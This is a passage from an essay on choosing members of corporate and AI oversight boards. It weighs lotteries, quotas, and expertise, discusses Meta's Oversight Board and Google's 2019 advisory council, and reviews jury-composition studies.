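One member with bail-hearing experience may not be enough to change a board's decision. On the nine-member board modeled on the bail survey, it took three such members to reverse the decision on juvenile misdemeanors by their ratings alone. A randomly drawn board of nine would include three or more only about 13 percent of the time.

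Political groups are large enough that a lottery seldom misses one completely, but it can still produce a lopsided board. The same board of nine allowed the use of juvenile misdemeanors only if its mean leaning was above about 1.5 on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 4 (very conservative). Suppose that a third of the public is at 2 and a sixth is at each of the other four points. By chance, about 12 percent of boards drawn by lot would have a mean of 1.5 or less and would forbid the use of juvenile misdemeanors for every defendant in that court, while the rest would allow it.

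Supporters of lotteries can reply that if a draw produces an unbalanced board, at least nobody arranged it. But an unbalanced draw could do more harm on a board than on a jury, which decides only one trial, because a board's rule could stay in force for years.

### Adding quotas to the draw

Organizers of citizens' assemblies use a stratified lottery to avoid an unrepresentative draw. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The organizers invite a large random sample of people, and those willing to take part form a pool of volunteers. The organizers then set quotas, such as exactly 50 women among 100 members and between 20 and 23 members with a college degree. Finally, a computer randomly selects a panel that meets every quota.

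On the board of nine, a quota of three liberals, three moderates and three conservatives would eliminate luck. Even if all three liberals were very liberal and no conservative was very conservative, the mean leaning would be 1.67, and the board would still allow the use of juvenile misdemeanors.

However, quotas give volunteers unequal chances. Suppose that 120 of 200 volunteers have degrees and that a board of 12 needs four graduates and eight non-graduates. Each graduate has a 3.3 percent chance of a seat (4 in 120), and each non-graduate has a 10 percent chance (8 in 80). *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) explains that exactly equal chances are impossible when quotas must correct for a lopsided pool.

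Large gaps also give people a reason to lie, since a graduate who hid her degree could roughly triple her chance of being picked. Lying is a bigger problem for political quotas than for quotas based on experience. A board could check court records to see whether a volunteer had a bail hearing, but it has no reliable way to check whether someone is a moderate.

When there are many overlapping quotas, keeping volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible takes some computing. Flanigan and colleagues published a method for this in *Nature*, and organizers now use it widely through free software. De Azevedo and Gölz point out a weakness in the method, which spreads the probability over only a few possible panels, so some volunteers may be able to serve only together, or never together. If a panel of two is drawn from four volunteers, A, B, C and D, a coin toss between the pairs AB and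 CD gives each person a 50 percent chance of serving. A draw among all six possible pairs gives the same chance but also lets A serve with C.

De Azevedo and Gölz therefore give every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. Drawing names at random until a panel met the quotas would achieve this but take far too long, so their software relies mainly on counting. It goes through the volunteers, counts how many acceptable panels would include each person and how many would not, and decides at random, in that proportion, whether to select them. It could handle 78 of 86 real assembly lotteries and failed only on those with unusually many quotas. The basic version leaves volunteers' chances of selection less equal than the earlier method does, but a second version lets organizers set those chances first and then makes the draw as random as possible.

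This approach leaves no discretion to whoever runs the software. The organizers still choose the quotas and, according to de Azevedo and Gölz, must justify them.

A board's designers can't avoid choosing which traits to represent by setting a quota for every one. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, note that six traits with three values each make more than 700 combinations, and quotas on single traits don't guarantee any particular combination. A panel could meet its quotas for conservatives and for former defendants without including a conservative former defendant.

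So a company could still influence the board's decision, which the lottery was supposed to prevent, by choosing whether to set political quotas. In the nine-member example, a company that wanted to be sure of using juvenile misdemeanors could insist on quotas, and one that wanted some chance of a ban could leave them out. Neither would have to pick any members, and each could defend its policy in public, the first by appealing to balance and the second to pure chance.

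Setting quotas still gives a company much less power than appointing people by name. Quotas are easy to publish in advance, and the company can't know which liberals or which former defendants it will get. Someone other than the company can also set them. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh wants a Canadian Senate chosen by stratified lottery, and Schwartzberg reports that he suggests letting the outgoing chamber decide which traits count in the next draw. An oversight board could adopt the same rule, although the quotas for its first members would have to come from somewhere else.

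Another way to reduce the number of quotas is to change the members regularly. Kalaycı and Micha studied permanent assemblies, such as the one in the German-speaking part of Belgium, where new panels replace old ones. They designed lotteries in which groups too small for a seat on every panel get one over a series of panels. On a board of 12, each seat stands for about 8.3 percent of the population, so a group of 5 percent is not entitled to one. Across two successive boards, each seat stands for about 4.2 percent, so the group is entitled to a seat on one of them. But the group might have no member when the board decides the question that matters most to that group, and with three-year terms like those on Meta's board, it could wait years for a seat.

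### Volunteers and dropouts

Courts can compel people to serve on juries, but a company can't compel anyone to sit on its board. Duren's case showed what happens to a jury pool when people can easily decline, and citizens' assemblies lose far more people this way. DemocracySpot's *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* and the earlier post it builds on, both by Paolo Spada and Tiago Peixoto, report that often only a small share of people invited to large assemblies agree to take part, sometimes less than 10 percent. For a 2017 British assembly on Brexit, 1,155 of 5,000 people agreed, or 23 percent. A standing board would ask for years of work instead of a few weekends, so its acceptance rate might well be lower.

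Quotas can correct a volunteer pool's mix of ages or education levels. But people who volunteer to argue about bail algorithms probably care more about them than their neighbors do, and quotas on age or education don't correct for that difference.

Spada and Peixoto also object to the common comparison of assemblies with opinion polls. Polls presented as representative of a country usually question more than 1,000 people, while most assemblies have about 70 members or fewer. To include one person from every combination of five traits (four with five equal groups each, plus gender), an assembly would need at least 1,250 members. Polls also add up opinions that people already hold, whereas assembly members may change their minds as they talk, so a poll's margin of error is of little use in predicting what an assembly will decide. The only study Spada and Peixoto knew of that compared random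 invitations with an open call for otherwise similar meetings found little difference in how inclusive the meetings were.

Some people also drop out after the draw. Suppose a board reserves three seats for people who have been through a bail hearing, and each has a 20 percent chance of leaving. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves is 49 percent, but the chance that all three leave is less than 1 percent. If they all have the same reason to leave, such as meetings during working hours, the chance of losing all three could be as high as 20 percent.

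Assemblies usually prepare for dropouts by choosing alternates or a slightly larger panel. Gambhir and colleagues designed an algorithm that picks the larger panel so that it should still roughly meet the quotas after people leave, even if they leave in groups and the estimates of who will leave are somewhat wrong. In their tests on real data, preparing for far more dropouts than actually occurred tended to give worse results than preparing for too few. Keeping the volunteers' chances closer to equal also made the final panel fit the quotas less well. A standing board can handle dropouts more easily by holding another draw when a seat falls vacant.

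Despite their criticism, Spada and Peixoto would keep the lottery. They think supporters should stop claiming that small assemblies represent the public, and should instead defend random selection as a fair way to decide who is left out. To show what can happen without a lottery, they cite an online town hall held by the Obama White House, where anyone could submit questions and vote on them. Seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalizing marijuana, after a campaign by a group that favored it. A lottery makes such campaigns much harder, because few of the group's supporters will be drawn. It would also make it harder for an advocacy group or a software vendor to fill an oversight board with its allies.

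Supporters of drawing members by lot would use quotas only to correct a specific, known failure. For instance, if a city's planning meetings attract developers but hardly any renters, the city should reserve places for renters and pay to recruit them. A bail board could justify reserving seats for former defendants if earlier consultations had missed them. To justify political quotas, it would first have to show that its volunteers leaned to one political side.

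## The case for putting competence and independence first

People who would neither reserve seats nor choose members by lot start from what a board needs to do its job. Some want members with the knowledge and judgment of appellate judges, who review the decisions of lower courts. Others think membership matters little until the board has binding powers, secure funding and access to the company's information. Many people hold both views, but someone negotiating with a company over a new board might have to choose between better members and a better contract.

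### A court for Facebook

In 2018, Noah Feldman, a law professor who advised Facebook about its Oversight Board, outlined an appeals system much like the American courts. The Cato Institute quoted and criticized his plan in a 2019 post. Feldman wanted the second-highest level staffed by paid contractors with careers of their own, generally in law. Above them would sit a "Facebook Supreme Court" of people with national or international reputations, such as retired constitutional judges, who would bring the court at least as much prestige as they gained from it.

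This design suits a board that reviews individual decisions, because such a board applies written rules to particular facts and has to explain its decisions, as appellate judges do. Even the Cato post granted that legal expertise might make users more willing to accept the board's decisions.

On this view, reserved political seats could lead members to bargain instead of judging each question on its merits. A member who holds a seat as a conservative or a liberal has a constituency to satisfy, and trading votes is one way to do that. On a bail board, conservatives might accept a ban on using juvenile misdemeanors if liberals accepted the use of age, even though the bail survey suggests that both groups would think using age unfair. Such a trade would be a scandal between judges. The risk is real, but it isn't limited to reserved seats, since any panel that aims for consensus gives its members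 a reason to trade.

Feldman wrote that the top judges "should reflect a broad political range" and come from different regions and cultures. Like supporters of reserved seats, he wants political range, but he would leave it to the judgment of whoever appoints the members.

Courts are also a less neutral model than they seem. A second Cato Institute post points out that a president nominates Supreme Court justices and the Senate confirms them, and both answer to voters. The justices are independent of voters only once in office. A company that copied the job security but not the elections would create a board with no link to the people it governs. The Cato Institute noted that Facebook's users never voted on its rules. The post used juries to make the point, arguing that experts might judge guilt more accurately but that a jury also brings in the community's idea of justice. Without some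 claim to represent users, the board would have no good answer to critics who called it rule by elites.

The usual remedy is to let interested groups nominate members. The Cato Institute was skeptical of this because groups organize when they care intensely about an issue, so their nominees will probably have unusual views. That concern is fair for boards that want members with direct experience. If advocacy groups choose the former defendants, the board may get committed campaigners instead of typical defendants. Drawing names from court records would reduce this risk.

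### Borrowed credentials

Some other scholars disliked the prestige that Feldman wanted members to bring to the board. Times Higher Education's *Scholars overseeing Facebook* (2021) reported that nine of the board's 20 members were academics, and that nearly all of those nine were lawyers. The other members included a former Danish prime minister and a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, called the choice of so many scholars "objectivity washing, or fairness washing, or credential washing – pick your favourite." Laurence Tribe of Harvard, a member of a rival group of critics called the Real Facebook Oversight Board, said Facebook was using its board to generate "a patina of legitimacy."

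Cohen's main complaint was that the board lacked power. It could not make binding rulings on the algorithms that decide how widely a post spreads, and she thought it cost Facebook little compared with what the company might save by avoiding regulation. If she is right, better-qualified members could make matters worse by making a weak board more convincing. But political balance or the inclusion of former defendants could do the same.

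Nicolas Suzor, a law professor and board member, replied that the board "isn't the whole solution" but could handle disputes that governments cannot settle one by one. He also conceded that the members, though distinguished, had gaps in their life experience and subject expertise.

Kenji Yoshino, another law professor on the board, addressed the charge in a podcast interview, Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino's *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (2026). He said he had not wanted to be a "heat shield" for Meta and had asked repeatedly before joining whether the board's decisions would bind the company. He also said he had seen no evidence that the board had slowed regulation, including the European Union's Digital Services Act. This is somewhat reassuring, but he is a board member, and nobody can observe which laws would have passed without the board.

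Kate Klonick, who studied the board's creation from inside the company, said several other platforms had considered similar boards but told her they did not need one because their reputations had not suffered as Meta's had. This supports Cohen's account of why companies create boards, although a board created to repair a reputation can still make good decisions.

### What independence requires

Campaigners have twice asked members of Meta's Oversight Board to resign over the board's lack of power. In July 2020, before the board had decided any cases, a coalition asked the American members to resign unless they could act quickly on voter suppression and climate denial, according to Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020). Later, more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others asked the whole board to resign because Meta had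 changed its fact-checking and moderation policies without consulting it, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) sets out conditions for a board that could resist such pressure from its company. Ronaldo Lemos is a Brazilian lawyer who also sits on Meta's Oversight Board. He and Yoshino want AI companies to create bodies that make binding decisions, publish their reasons and receive a public reply to any advice. The company should not be able to take back the funding. Members should serve staggered fixed terms, be removed only for misconduct or a similar cause, and control who joins them. The board should also apply standards that the company can't rewrite, such as international human rights law.

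In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos used these conditions to criticize the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. They objected that the trust's governing agreement was secret, that its trustees served only one-year terms, and that shareholders could override the trust. Anthropic disclosed more about the trust in its October filing to go public, including that trustees may not directly hold company stock.

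They also say overseers must be "both independent and representative," and they use "representative" to mean drawn from different parts of the world and different cultures. They do not mention political leaning or direct experience, so a board could meet all their conditions with members who had similar politics and had never had a post removed.

The full board made a similar argument that autumn in an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). According to a summary by Sina Finance (2026), the board wrote that any oversight body needs diverse members, must not work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four other open letters from that year, including one signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies.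 All four treated independent oversight as essential, though few people signed more than one and the groups of signatories had different priorities.

Meta's Oversight Board shows how hard the funding condition is to meet. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Carozza announced that Meta had committed money through 2028 and would pay it into an irrevocable trust. Meta can't take that money back but can decline to add more. In April 2026, GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* cited an Engadget report that investment in the board was dwindling and that Meta had so far refused to let it work with other companies.

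Yoshino said that if the board were starting today, it should have funders besides Meta. He and others had tried to interest other companies, but those companies saw the board as controlled by Meta and did not want to help a competitor look good. They could also read the board's published opinions for free, so transparency, one of Yoshino and Lemos's conditions, made it harder to reduce the board's financial dependence on Meta.

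Binding power may matter less than the campaigners assume. Yoshino thinks the board's recommendations have had more effect than its binding rulings, many of which corrected plain mistakes. In one case, moderators had missed a post that used a picture of a curtain to encourage transgender people to kill themselves. The order to remove it affected only that post, while advice on training moderators could affect many. By the board's count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75 percent of its recommendations, including one to label manipulated media. However, the board may avoid recommendations it expects Meta to refuse, and Meta may listen partly because the board has binding powers.

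Yoshino and Lemos's list omits access to information, although Yoshino described the board's view of Meta as a "keyhole." A board that checks technical claims would need much more access than that, whoever its members were.

Composition still matters, and it matters more when a board has more power. In the nine-member bail example, changing the board's politics changed 12.5 percent of its rules. If a company followed three-quarters of its board's advice regardless of content, the same change would affect about 9 percent of the company's final rules. If it followed only the advice it already agreed with, the effect could disappear.

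### Google's 2019 council

Google's attempt to set up an outside board led to the best-known dispute over a political appointment. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president of global affairs, announced the eight members of the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Five were academics: the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The others were the former diplomat William Burns; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

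The council was to meet four times in 2019, discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and publish a summary. *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) reports that Google said it had looked for people who knew things its staff did not, who differed widely from one another, and who would criticize the company bluntly but also listen and change their minds. Bryson's contacts at Google told her that no member was there to represent a particular class of people.

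Acquisti withdrew on March 30 without mentioning James, saying the council was not "the right forum" for him to work on fairness and rights. On April 1, Google employees published a letter demanding her removal, which Gizmodo reproduced in full. They called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and argued that a seat on the council would endorse her views. Someone involved in choosing her had defended the appointment as "diversity of thought," which the employees called a misuse of the language of diversity. They wanted Google to put representatives of vulnerable communities at the center of its decisions.

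By that evening, 855 employees and 143 others had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The magazine reported that people also objected to Gibbens because thousands of employees had opposed Google's work on military drones. It suggested that Google had picked the two women to appease critics on the right. By April 4, more than 2,300 employees and 300 outsiders had signed, according to the organizers' statement in The Register (2019). That day, nine days after the announcement, Google said the council "can't function as we wanted" and ended it before it had ever met.

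In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) wrote that she had accepted the invitation to contribute "as a conservative leader" and to test her ideas against people who disagreed. She accused Google of giving in to a "rage mob." She also described being one of two dozen Black children who integrated a white school in Virginia in 1961, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs.

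James's reply complicates the employees' proposal. They wanted members who had experienced discrimination, and she had experienced a lot of it, though not the anti-transgender or anti-immigrant kind that most concerned them. Anyone who reserves a seat for direct experience has to specify which experience counts and accept that people who have had it may hold unwelcome opinions.

### Why the council failed

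A political appointment doesn't have to end a board. Meta's board has had prominent conservative and libertarian members for years without breaking up, and most of Axon's ethics board resigned because the company had ignored it, not because of anyone's politics. The protest over Google's council was mainly about James, who was in effect its conservative member. But Google had reserved no political seats and published no rule that explained her selection, and one prominent conservative among eight people is not political balance. Bryson told The Register she was disappointed that Google could not explain its choices. The three boards differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the cause of their different outcomes.

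A more convincing reading blames Google, which picked every member, gave the council no power and abandoned it under pressure. Futurism noted that the members were also unpaid. The council met almost none of the conditions that Yoshino and Lemos later proposed:

| Condition | Google's council |
|---|---|
| Binding decisions | Advice only |
| Funding the company can't take back | None announced |
| Control over its own membership | Google chose all eight members |
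| Fixed, staggered terms | All eight terms covered 2019, and Google could end them early |
| Members from around the world | Partly: half worked mainly in the United States |
| Published, reasoned decisions | A summary of discussions |
| Public replies from the company | None promised |

Secure terms would have stopped Google from closing the council in a week. But the employees objected to James having even an advisory seat, so giving the council more power would probably not have satisfied them and might well have angered them more. Independence can protect a controversial member from removal without making people outside the board accept that member.

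The journalist Kelsey Piper drew a different lesson in a Vox article quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019). She wanted a board that met more often and made specific public recommendations, and she wanted Google to tell the board whether it had followed them. Bryson was less troubled by the council's limited role, since Google had never meant it to control the company. Google had planned a whole day for the council to test a facial recognition policy, and Bryson thought people would be less safe without that criticism. Because the council never met, its history is evidence about how a board can lose support, but not about whether political diversity improves its advice.

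### Experts disagree about values too

Even a secure board of highly qualified people would have to decide questions that expertise doesn't settle. Yoshino proposes relying on international human rights law, because he considers ethics "too subjective" and too insular when a small group of philosophers decides what it requires. Shared legal standards narrow the room for personal values but do not eliminate it, as one of his own examples shows.

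Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, gave a long speech that included a threat to beat his political opponents with bats. The board judged that the speech incited violence, partly because of past events in the country, and ordered Meta to take the video down. Meta had disagreed, and Yoshino called its position "totally arguable." Both sides knew the rules and had watched the same speech, but they differed over how much weight to give one passage and the speaker's history. Another equally competent board might therefore have decided the other way.

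The bail survey raises a similar concern about rule-setting, since political leaning predicted most of the fairness ratings and education predicted none. This gives no reason to expect that choosing educated members would remove the political gap. However, the survey measured education rather than expertise, so it did not test whether left and right agree more closely among specialists.

A board could put competence first and still seek political diversity, as Feldman proposed. It could require every candidate to understand bail decisions and basic statistics, and then choose liberals, moderates and conservatives from those who qualify. This works only if enough people of each leaning qualify. If a list of 30 qualified candidates included only three conservatives, a rule requiring three conservatives on the board would give all three a seat, with no choice among them.

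A board can also learn from the direct experience of people who aren't voting members. Just Security proposes several separate checks on AI companies, including independent oversight boards, academic labs and "user councils." A council of former defendants could tell a bail board about things its members had never seen, and the former defendants wouldn't also need to know statistics. But the board would be free to ignore the council, just as Google was free to ignore its own.

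## Does the racial make-up of a jury change its verdicts?

The respondents in the bail survey answered alone, so their answers don't show whether changing a group's members would change its decisions. Juries can provide evidence on this because courts keep records of thousands of real group decisions and choose jurors partly by chance. Most of this research is about race, so it bears on political leaning and direct experience only indirectly, by showing how much a few members who differ from the rest can change a group's decision.

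### Why comparing seated juries misleads

The obvious method is to compare conviction rates across many trials whose juries differ in racial make-up. Bradbury and Williams (2012) did this in *Diversity and Citizen Participation* and found that juries with larger shares of white and Hispanic members convicted more often. Such comparisons can mislead because lawyers help decide who sits on a jury, and they know the case. A prosecutor worried about a weak case against a Black defendant may use peremptory challenges to remove Black jurors, while one with a strong case may not bother.

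Comparing the conviction rates of all-white and mixed juries can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that every jury, regardless of race, convicts in 90 percent of strong cases and 50 percent of weak ones. A county holds 100 trials of each kind, and after the lawyers' challenges, 80 of the weak cases and 40 of the strong ones have all-white juries. The all-white juries will convict in 63 percent of their trials and the mixed juries in 80 percent of theirs. Someone who compared only these two rates would conclude that Black jurors make convictions more likely, although race has no effect on verdicts in this county. If the lawyers' challenges had instead left all-white juries mostly in the strong cases, the same comparison could make Black jurors appear to reduce convictions.

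Researchers can reduce the problem by accounting for the strength of the evidence. *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition, Trial Outcomes, and Attorney Preferences* (Lehmann and Smith, 2013) used felony trials from Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., in which the judges had assessed the evidence and the lawyers' skill. Juries with more Black members convicted on fewer counts, mainly when both the defendant and the victim were Black. Juries with higher incomes or more religious members acquitted on fewer counts.

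These effects were small compared with the effect of the evidence. Replacing four Black jurors on a jury of 12 with jurors who were not Black would reduce acquittals by as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in the strength of the evidence. But a judge's assessment cannot capture everything a lawyer knows when deciding whom to remove, and Lehmann and Smith acknowledge that jury selection is a serious potential source of error in studies like theirs.

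A better method is to compare trials by the make-up of the jury pool before the lawyers have removed anyone. Courts summon people at random for a given day and send a random group of those who turn up to each courtroom. One trial may get a pool with several Black members and a similar trial the next day a pool with none, regardless of the strength of either case. If average verdicts differ between trials with different pools by more than chance would explain, the pool must be the reason.

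The drawback is that the method measures the effect of the jury pool, not of the seated jury, which also depends on the lawyers' choices during jury selection.

### Two counties in Florida

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson used this method in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012) to study felony trials in Sarasota and Lake counties, which are both mostly white. The average pool had about 27 people, and 36 percent of pools had no Black member. The formula for boards drawn by lot gives roughly the same share if 4 percent of the people who reported for jury duty were Black.

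When the jury pool had no Black members, juries convicted 81 percent of Black defendants and 66 percent of white defendants. When it had at least one, they convicted 71 percent of Black defendants and 73 percent of white defendants. The gap went from 15 points against Black defendants to two points against white defendants, partly because juries convicted white defendants more often. The economists also found that comparing only the seated juries would have made the effect of race look much smaller.

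It is surprising that one person among 27 could matter so much, especially since only about 40 percent of trials with a Black member in the pool had a Black juror. If seated Black jurors were the whole explanation, their presence would have to lower the conviction rate of Black defendants by about 25 points (10 divided by 0.4), which seems like a lot. However, a pool member who never sits can still affect a verdict, because a lawyer who uses a challenge on that person has one fewer to use on others.

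The Florida results can't show which verdicts were right. Because the jury pools were determined by chance, the cases against Black defendants should have been about equally strong whether or not the pool had a Black member, so some verdicts must have depended on who happened to report for jury duty. But the lower conviction rate could mean that juries convicted fewer innocent people or that they acquitted more guilty ones, and court records don't show who was guilty. The nearly equal rates of 71 and 73 percent don't prove fairness either, since the evidence against Black defendants may have been stronger or weaker on average than the evidence against white defendants.

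### Neighborhoods in Harris County, Texas

In *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences* (2021), the same economists, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, later estimated what would happen if jury pools matched the local population. They used records on about 300,000 people who reported for jury duty between 2005 and 2012 in Harris County, which includes Houston. The court had not recorded jurors' race, so they used zip codes. They divided each zip code's share of the people in jury pools by its share of the county's adults. A ratio of 1 means that a zip code was represented in proportion to its adult population.

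A quarter of zip codes had ratios below 0.61 and another quarter had ratios above 1.39. The over-represented neighborhoods were on average 65 percent white and 10 percent Black, with a median family income of about $77,000. The under-represented ones were 26 percent white, 26 percent Black and 42 percent Hispanic, with a median income half as high. Nearly all of this imbalance was present before the lawyers questioned anyone. It could not be determined from the records whether the imbalance came from the master list of names or from people not responding, but the Houston Chronicle reported in 2013 that fewer than a third of the people summoned in the county appeared.

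Anwar and colleagues then examined 734 trials in which the defendant could receive a life sentence and the jury decided both guilt and punishment. (Texas is one of six states where juries set sentences in cases without the death penalty.) The defendant was Black in 436 of these trials. Matching trials to pools was difficult because the case numbers in the jury records were sometimes wrong, and they could match only 62 percent of trials. When they tested their method on 62 trials that a court clerk had matched by hand, every match it made was correct.

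They also checked that chance had determined the jury pools. They tested 168 possible links between features of the pools and facts about the defendants and charges, such as age, race and prior felonies. Five were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance.

To measure the effect on trials, Anwar and colleagues divided pool members into four equal groups according to how over-represented their neighborhoods were. For each additional 10 percentage points of the pool that came from the most over-represented group (six to seven people in a typical pool of 65), Black defendants' sentences were 9.2 years longer and their chance of a life sentence was 8.8 percentage points higher. They counted an acquittal as zero years and a life sentence as 99. They found no significant effect for white and Hispanic defendants, although only 104 defendants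 were white.

The estimate for equal representation comes from the same regression, which predicts a Black defendant's sentence as 12.6 years, plus 3.2 times the share of the pool from the most under-represented group, plus 92.1 times the share from the most over-represented group. In the actual pools both shares averaged 25 percent, which gives 36.5 years. If pools matched the adult population, the shares would be 46 percent and 12 percent, and the predicted sentence would fall to 25.2 years. For their simulation, Anwar and colleagues used a version that treats the two middle groups slightly differently, which gives 37.0 and 24.8 years.

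They repeated the calculation with 19 groups instead of four, which brings each neighborhood closer to its exact share:

| Outcome for Black defendants | Actual figure | Model's estimate, existing pools | Model's estimate, representative pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sentence | 37.0 years | 37.0 years | 22.4 years |
| Median sentence | 27.5 years | 31.5 years | 16.0 years |
| Share given a life sentence | 13.1% | 10.7% | 2.3% |

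Anwar and colleagues summarize their results as a 50 percent fall in the median sentence and a 67 percent fall in the chance of a life sentence. The 67 percent figure is close to their result with four groups, where the chance fell from 11.9 to 4.2 percent, and is smaller than the one in the table. Representative pools might also affect defendants who never go to trial, because lawyers negotiate plea deals with the likely verdict in mind.

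Anwar and colleagues regard these estimates as an upper bound. Their population figures came from the 2000 census, so fast-growing suburbs looked more over-represented than they were. The calculation also assumes that additional jurors from each neighborhood would judge as its current jurors do. The result for life sentences easily meets the usual standard of statistical significance, but the result for the median narrowly misses it. The make-up of the pool accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in Black defendants' sentences, so it would be little help in predicting the outcome of a particular trial.

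The Texas study had no data on jurors' race, so it also can't show that race was the reason. Black defendants were more likely to receive life sentences when more of the jury pool came from heavily white neighborhoods, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for neighborhood income, education and immigration. People in racially mixed neighborhoods may judge Black defendants differently, whatever their own race.

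A court can make its jury pools more representative without knowing which trait affects verdicts. A handful of places mail extra summonses to under-represented neighborhoods, which also makes the pool more balanced on any relevant trait that varies by neighborhood. But if an oversight board reserves seats by race when income is what affects decisions, those seats may change little.

### White jurors on mixed juries

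Because court records don't show what jurors say to one another, the psychologist Samuel Sommers ran 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan (Sommers 2006, *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*). Fifteen juries had four white and two Black members, and 14 had only white members. Of the 200 participants, 121 were on jury duty at the county courthouse, and the rest had responded to newspaper advertisements. They watched a half-hour video summary of the real trial of a Black man charged with sexually assaulting white victims. Each participant voted privately, and then each jury had up to an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

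Sommers avoided juries with a single Black member because earlier research suggested that a person with no allies is especially likely to stay quiet or give in. His results therefore apply to a minority of two.

The most striking difference appeared before anyone had discussed the case. In a private vote, 50.5 percent of jurors on all-white juries voted guilty, compared with 33.8 percent of white jurors and 23.3 percent of Black jurors on mixed juries. White jurors on mixed juries could see who else was on their jury, but they hadn't yet heard a Black juror say anything about the case.

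Their discussions differed too:

| Average per jury | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 50.7 minutes | 38.5 minutes |
| Facts of the case discussed (out of 46) | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Race-related issues raised | 3.8 | 2.1 |

White jurors were responsible for much of this. On mixed juries they each raised 5.3 new facts on average, compared with 4.3 on all-white juries, and they made fewer errors. Black jurors raised 4.7 facts each, so their knowledge does not by itself explain why mixed juries discussed more facts. Black jurors did raise the most race-related issues. Jurors brought up racism on five of the all-white juries, and each time somebody objected to discussing it. On the mixed juries, somebody objected in only two of the nine cases where it came up.

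Sommers suggested that sitting with Black jurors made white jurors more concerned about being prejudiced, and so more careful. He did not measure that concern directly, but another result from the experiment fits his explanation. Half the juries first answered written questions about racism, including whether they had biases that might stop them from judging a Black defendant fairly. Before discussion, 34 percent of these jurors voted guilty, compared with 47 percent of the jurors whose questions did not mention race.

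The questionnaire's effect was nearly two-thirds as large as that of a jury's make-up, so a board might get some of the benefit of diverse members by changing its procedure. Lima and colleagues tried a short text on historical discrimination, but it had no such effect, perhaps because reading about other people's prejudice is easier than answering a question about one's own.

This experiment can't show whether mixed juries reach different verdicts, because only one of the 29 juries convicted, an all-white one. Most of the others acquitted, and the rest ran out of time. The results on the quality of discussion also rest on 29 groups. The people who scored the videotapes could see each jury's make-up, although they did not know what Sommers expected. Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg (2025), in *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups*, note that Hakstian and colleagues ran a similar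 experiment in 2022 and reached somewhat different conclusions about how broad and accurate the discussions were. The shift in white jurors' private votes is probably the more reliable result, since it comes from 170 white participants.

### Punitive damages in Phoenix

Verdicts can be compared in a much larger experiment, which Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues (2024) analyzed in *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies*. Other researchers had randomly assigned 2,694 people to 449 six-person mock juries. A survey firm had recruited the participants in Phoenix, Arizona, and 85 percent were white. As a result, 154 juries had no person of color and 87 had two or more. Unlike Sommers's experiment, this one also included many juries with exactly one person of color (208).

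Each jury considered one of 15 civil cases in which somebody blamed a company for an injury. In one, a woman drove around crossing gates that a parked train had kept down for more than an hour, and a train hit her. The jury had to agree unanimously on how severely to punish the company, on a scale from 0 to 8, and on the amount of punitive damages. Some juries discussed the scale first, and others started with the money. Jurors wrote down their own preferences before each discussion.

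Before any discussion, people of color generally wanted harsher punishment than white people did, but jurors' opinions showed no clear link to who else was on their jury. After the first discussion, jurors who had sat with two or more people of color privately wanted harsher punishment than jurors who had sat only with white people. The gap was almost 10 percent of the full range on the severity scale, or about three-quarters of a point out of 8, and about 5 or 6 percent of the range for the money. Karpowitz and colleagues found that jurors who had sat with one person of color were roughly in the middle. Opinions shifted among both white jurors and jurors of color.

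Karpowitz and colleagues report in their Journal of Politics blog post, *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, that juries with more people of color were neither harsher nor more lenient than all-white juries. One reason was that jurors of color had less influence when they disagreed with their group. Any juror whose opinion is far from everyone else's will have trouble moving the verdict toward it, but this disadvantage was about 50 percent larger for jurors of color than for white jurors who disagreed just as strongly.

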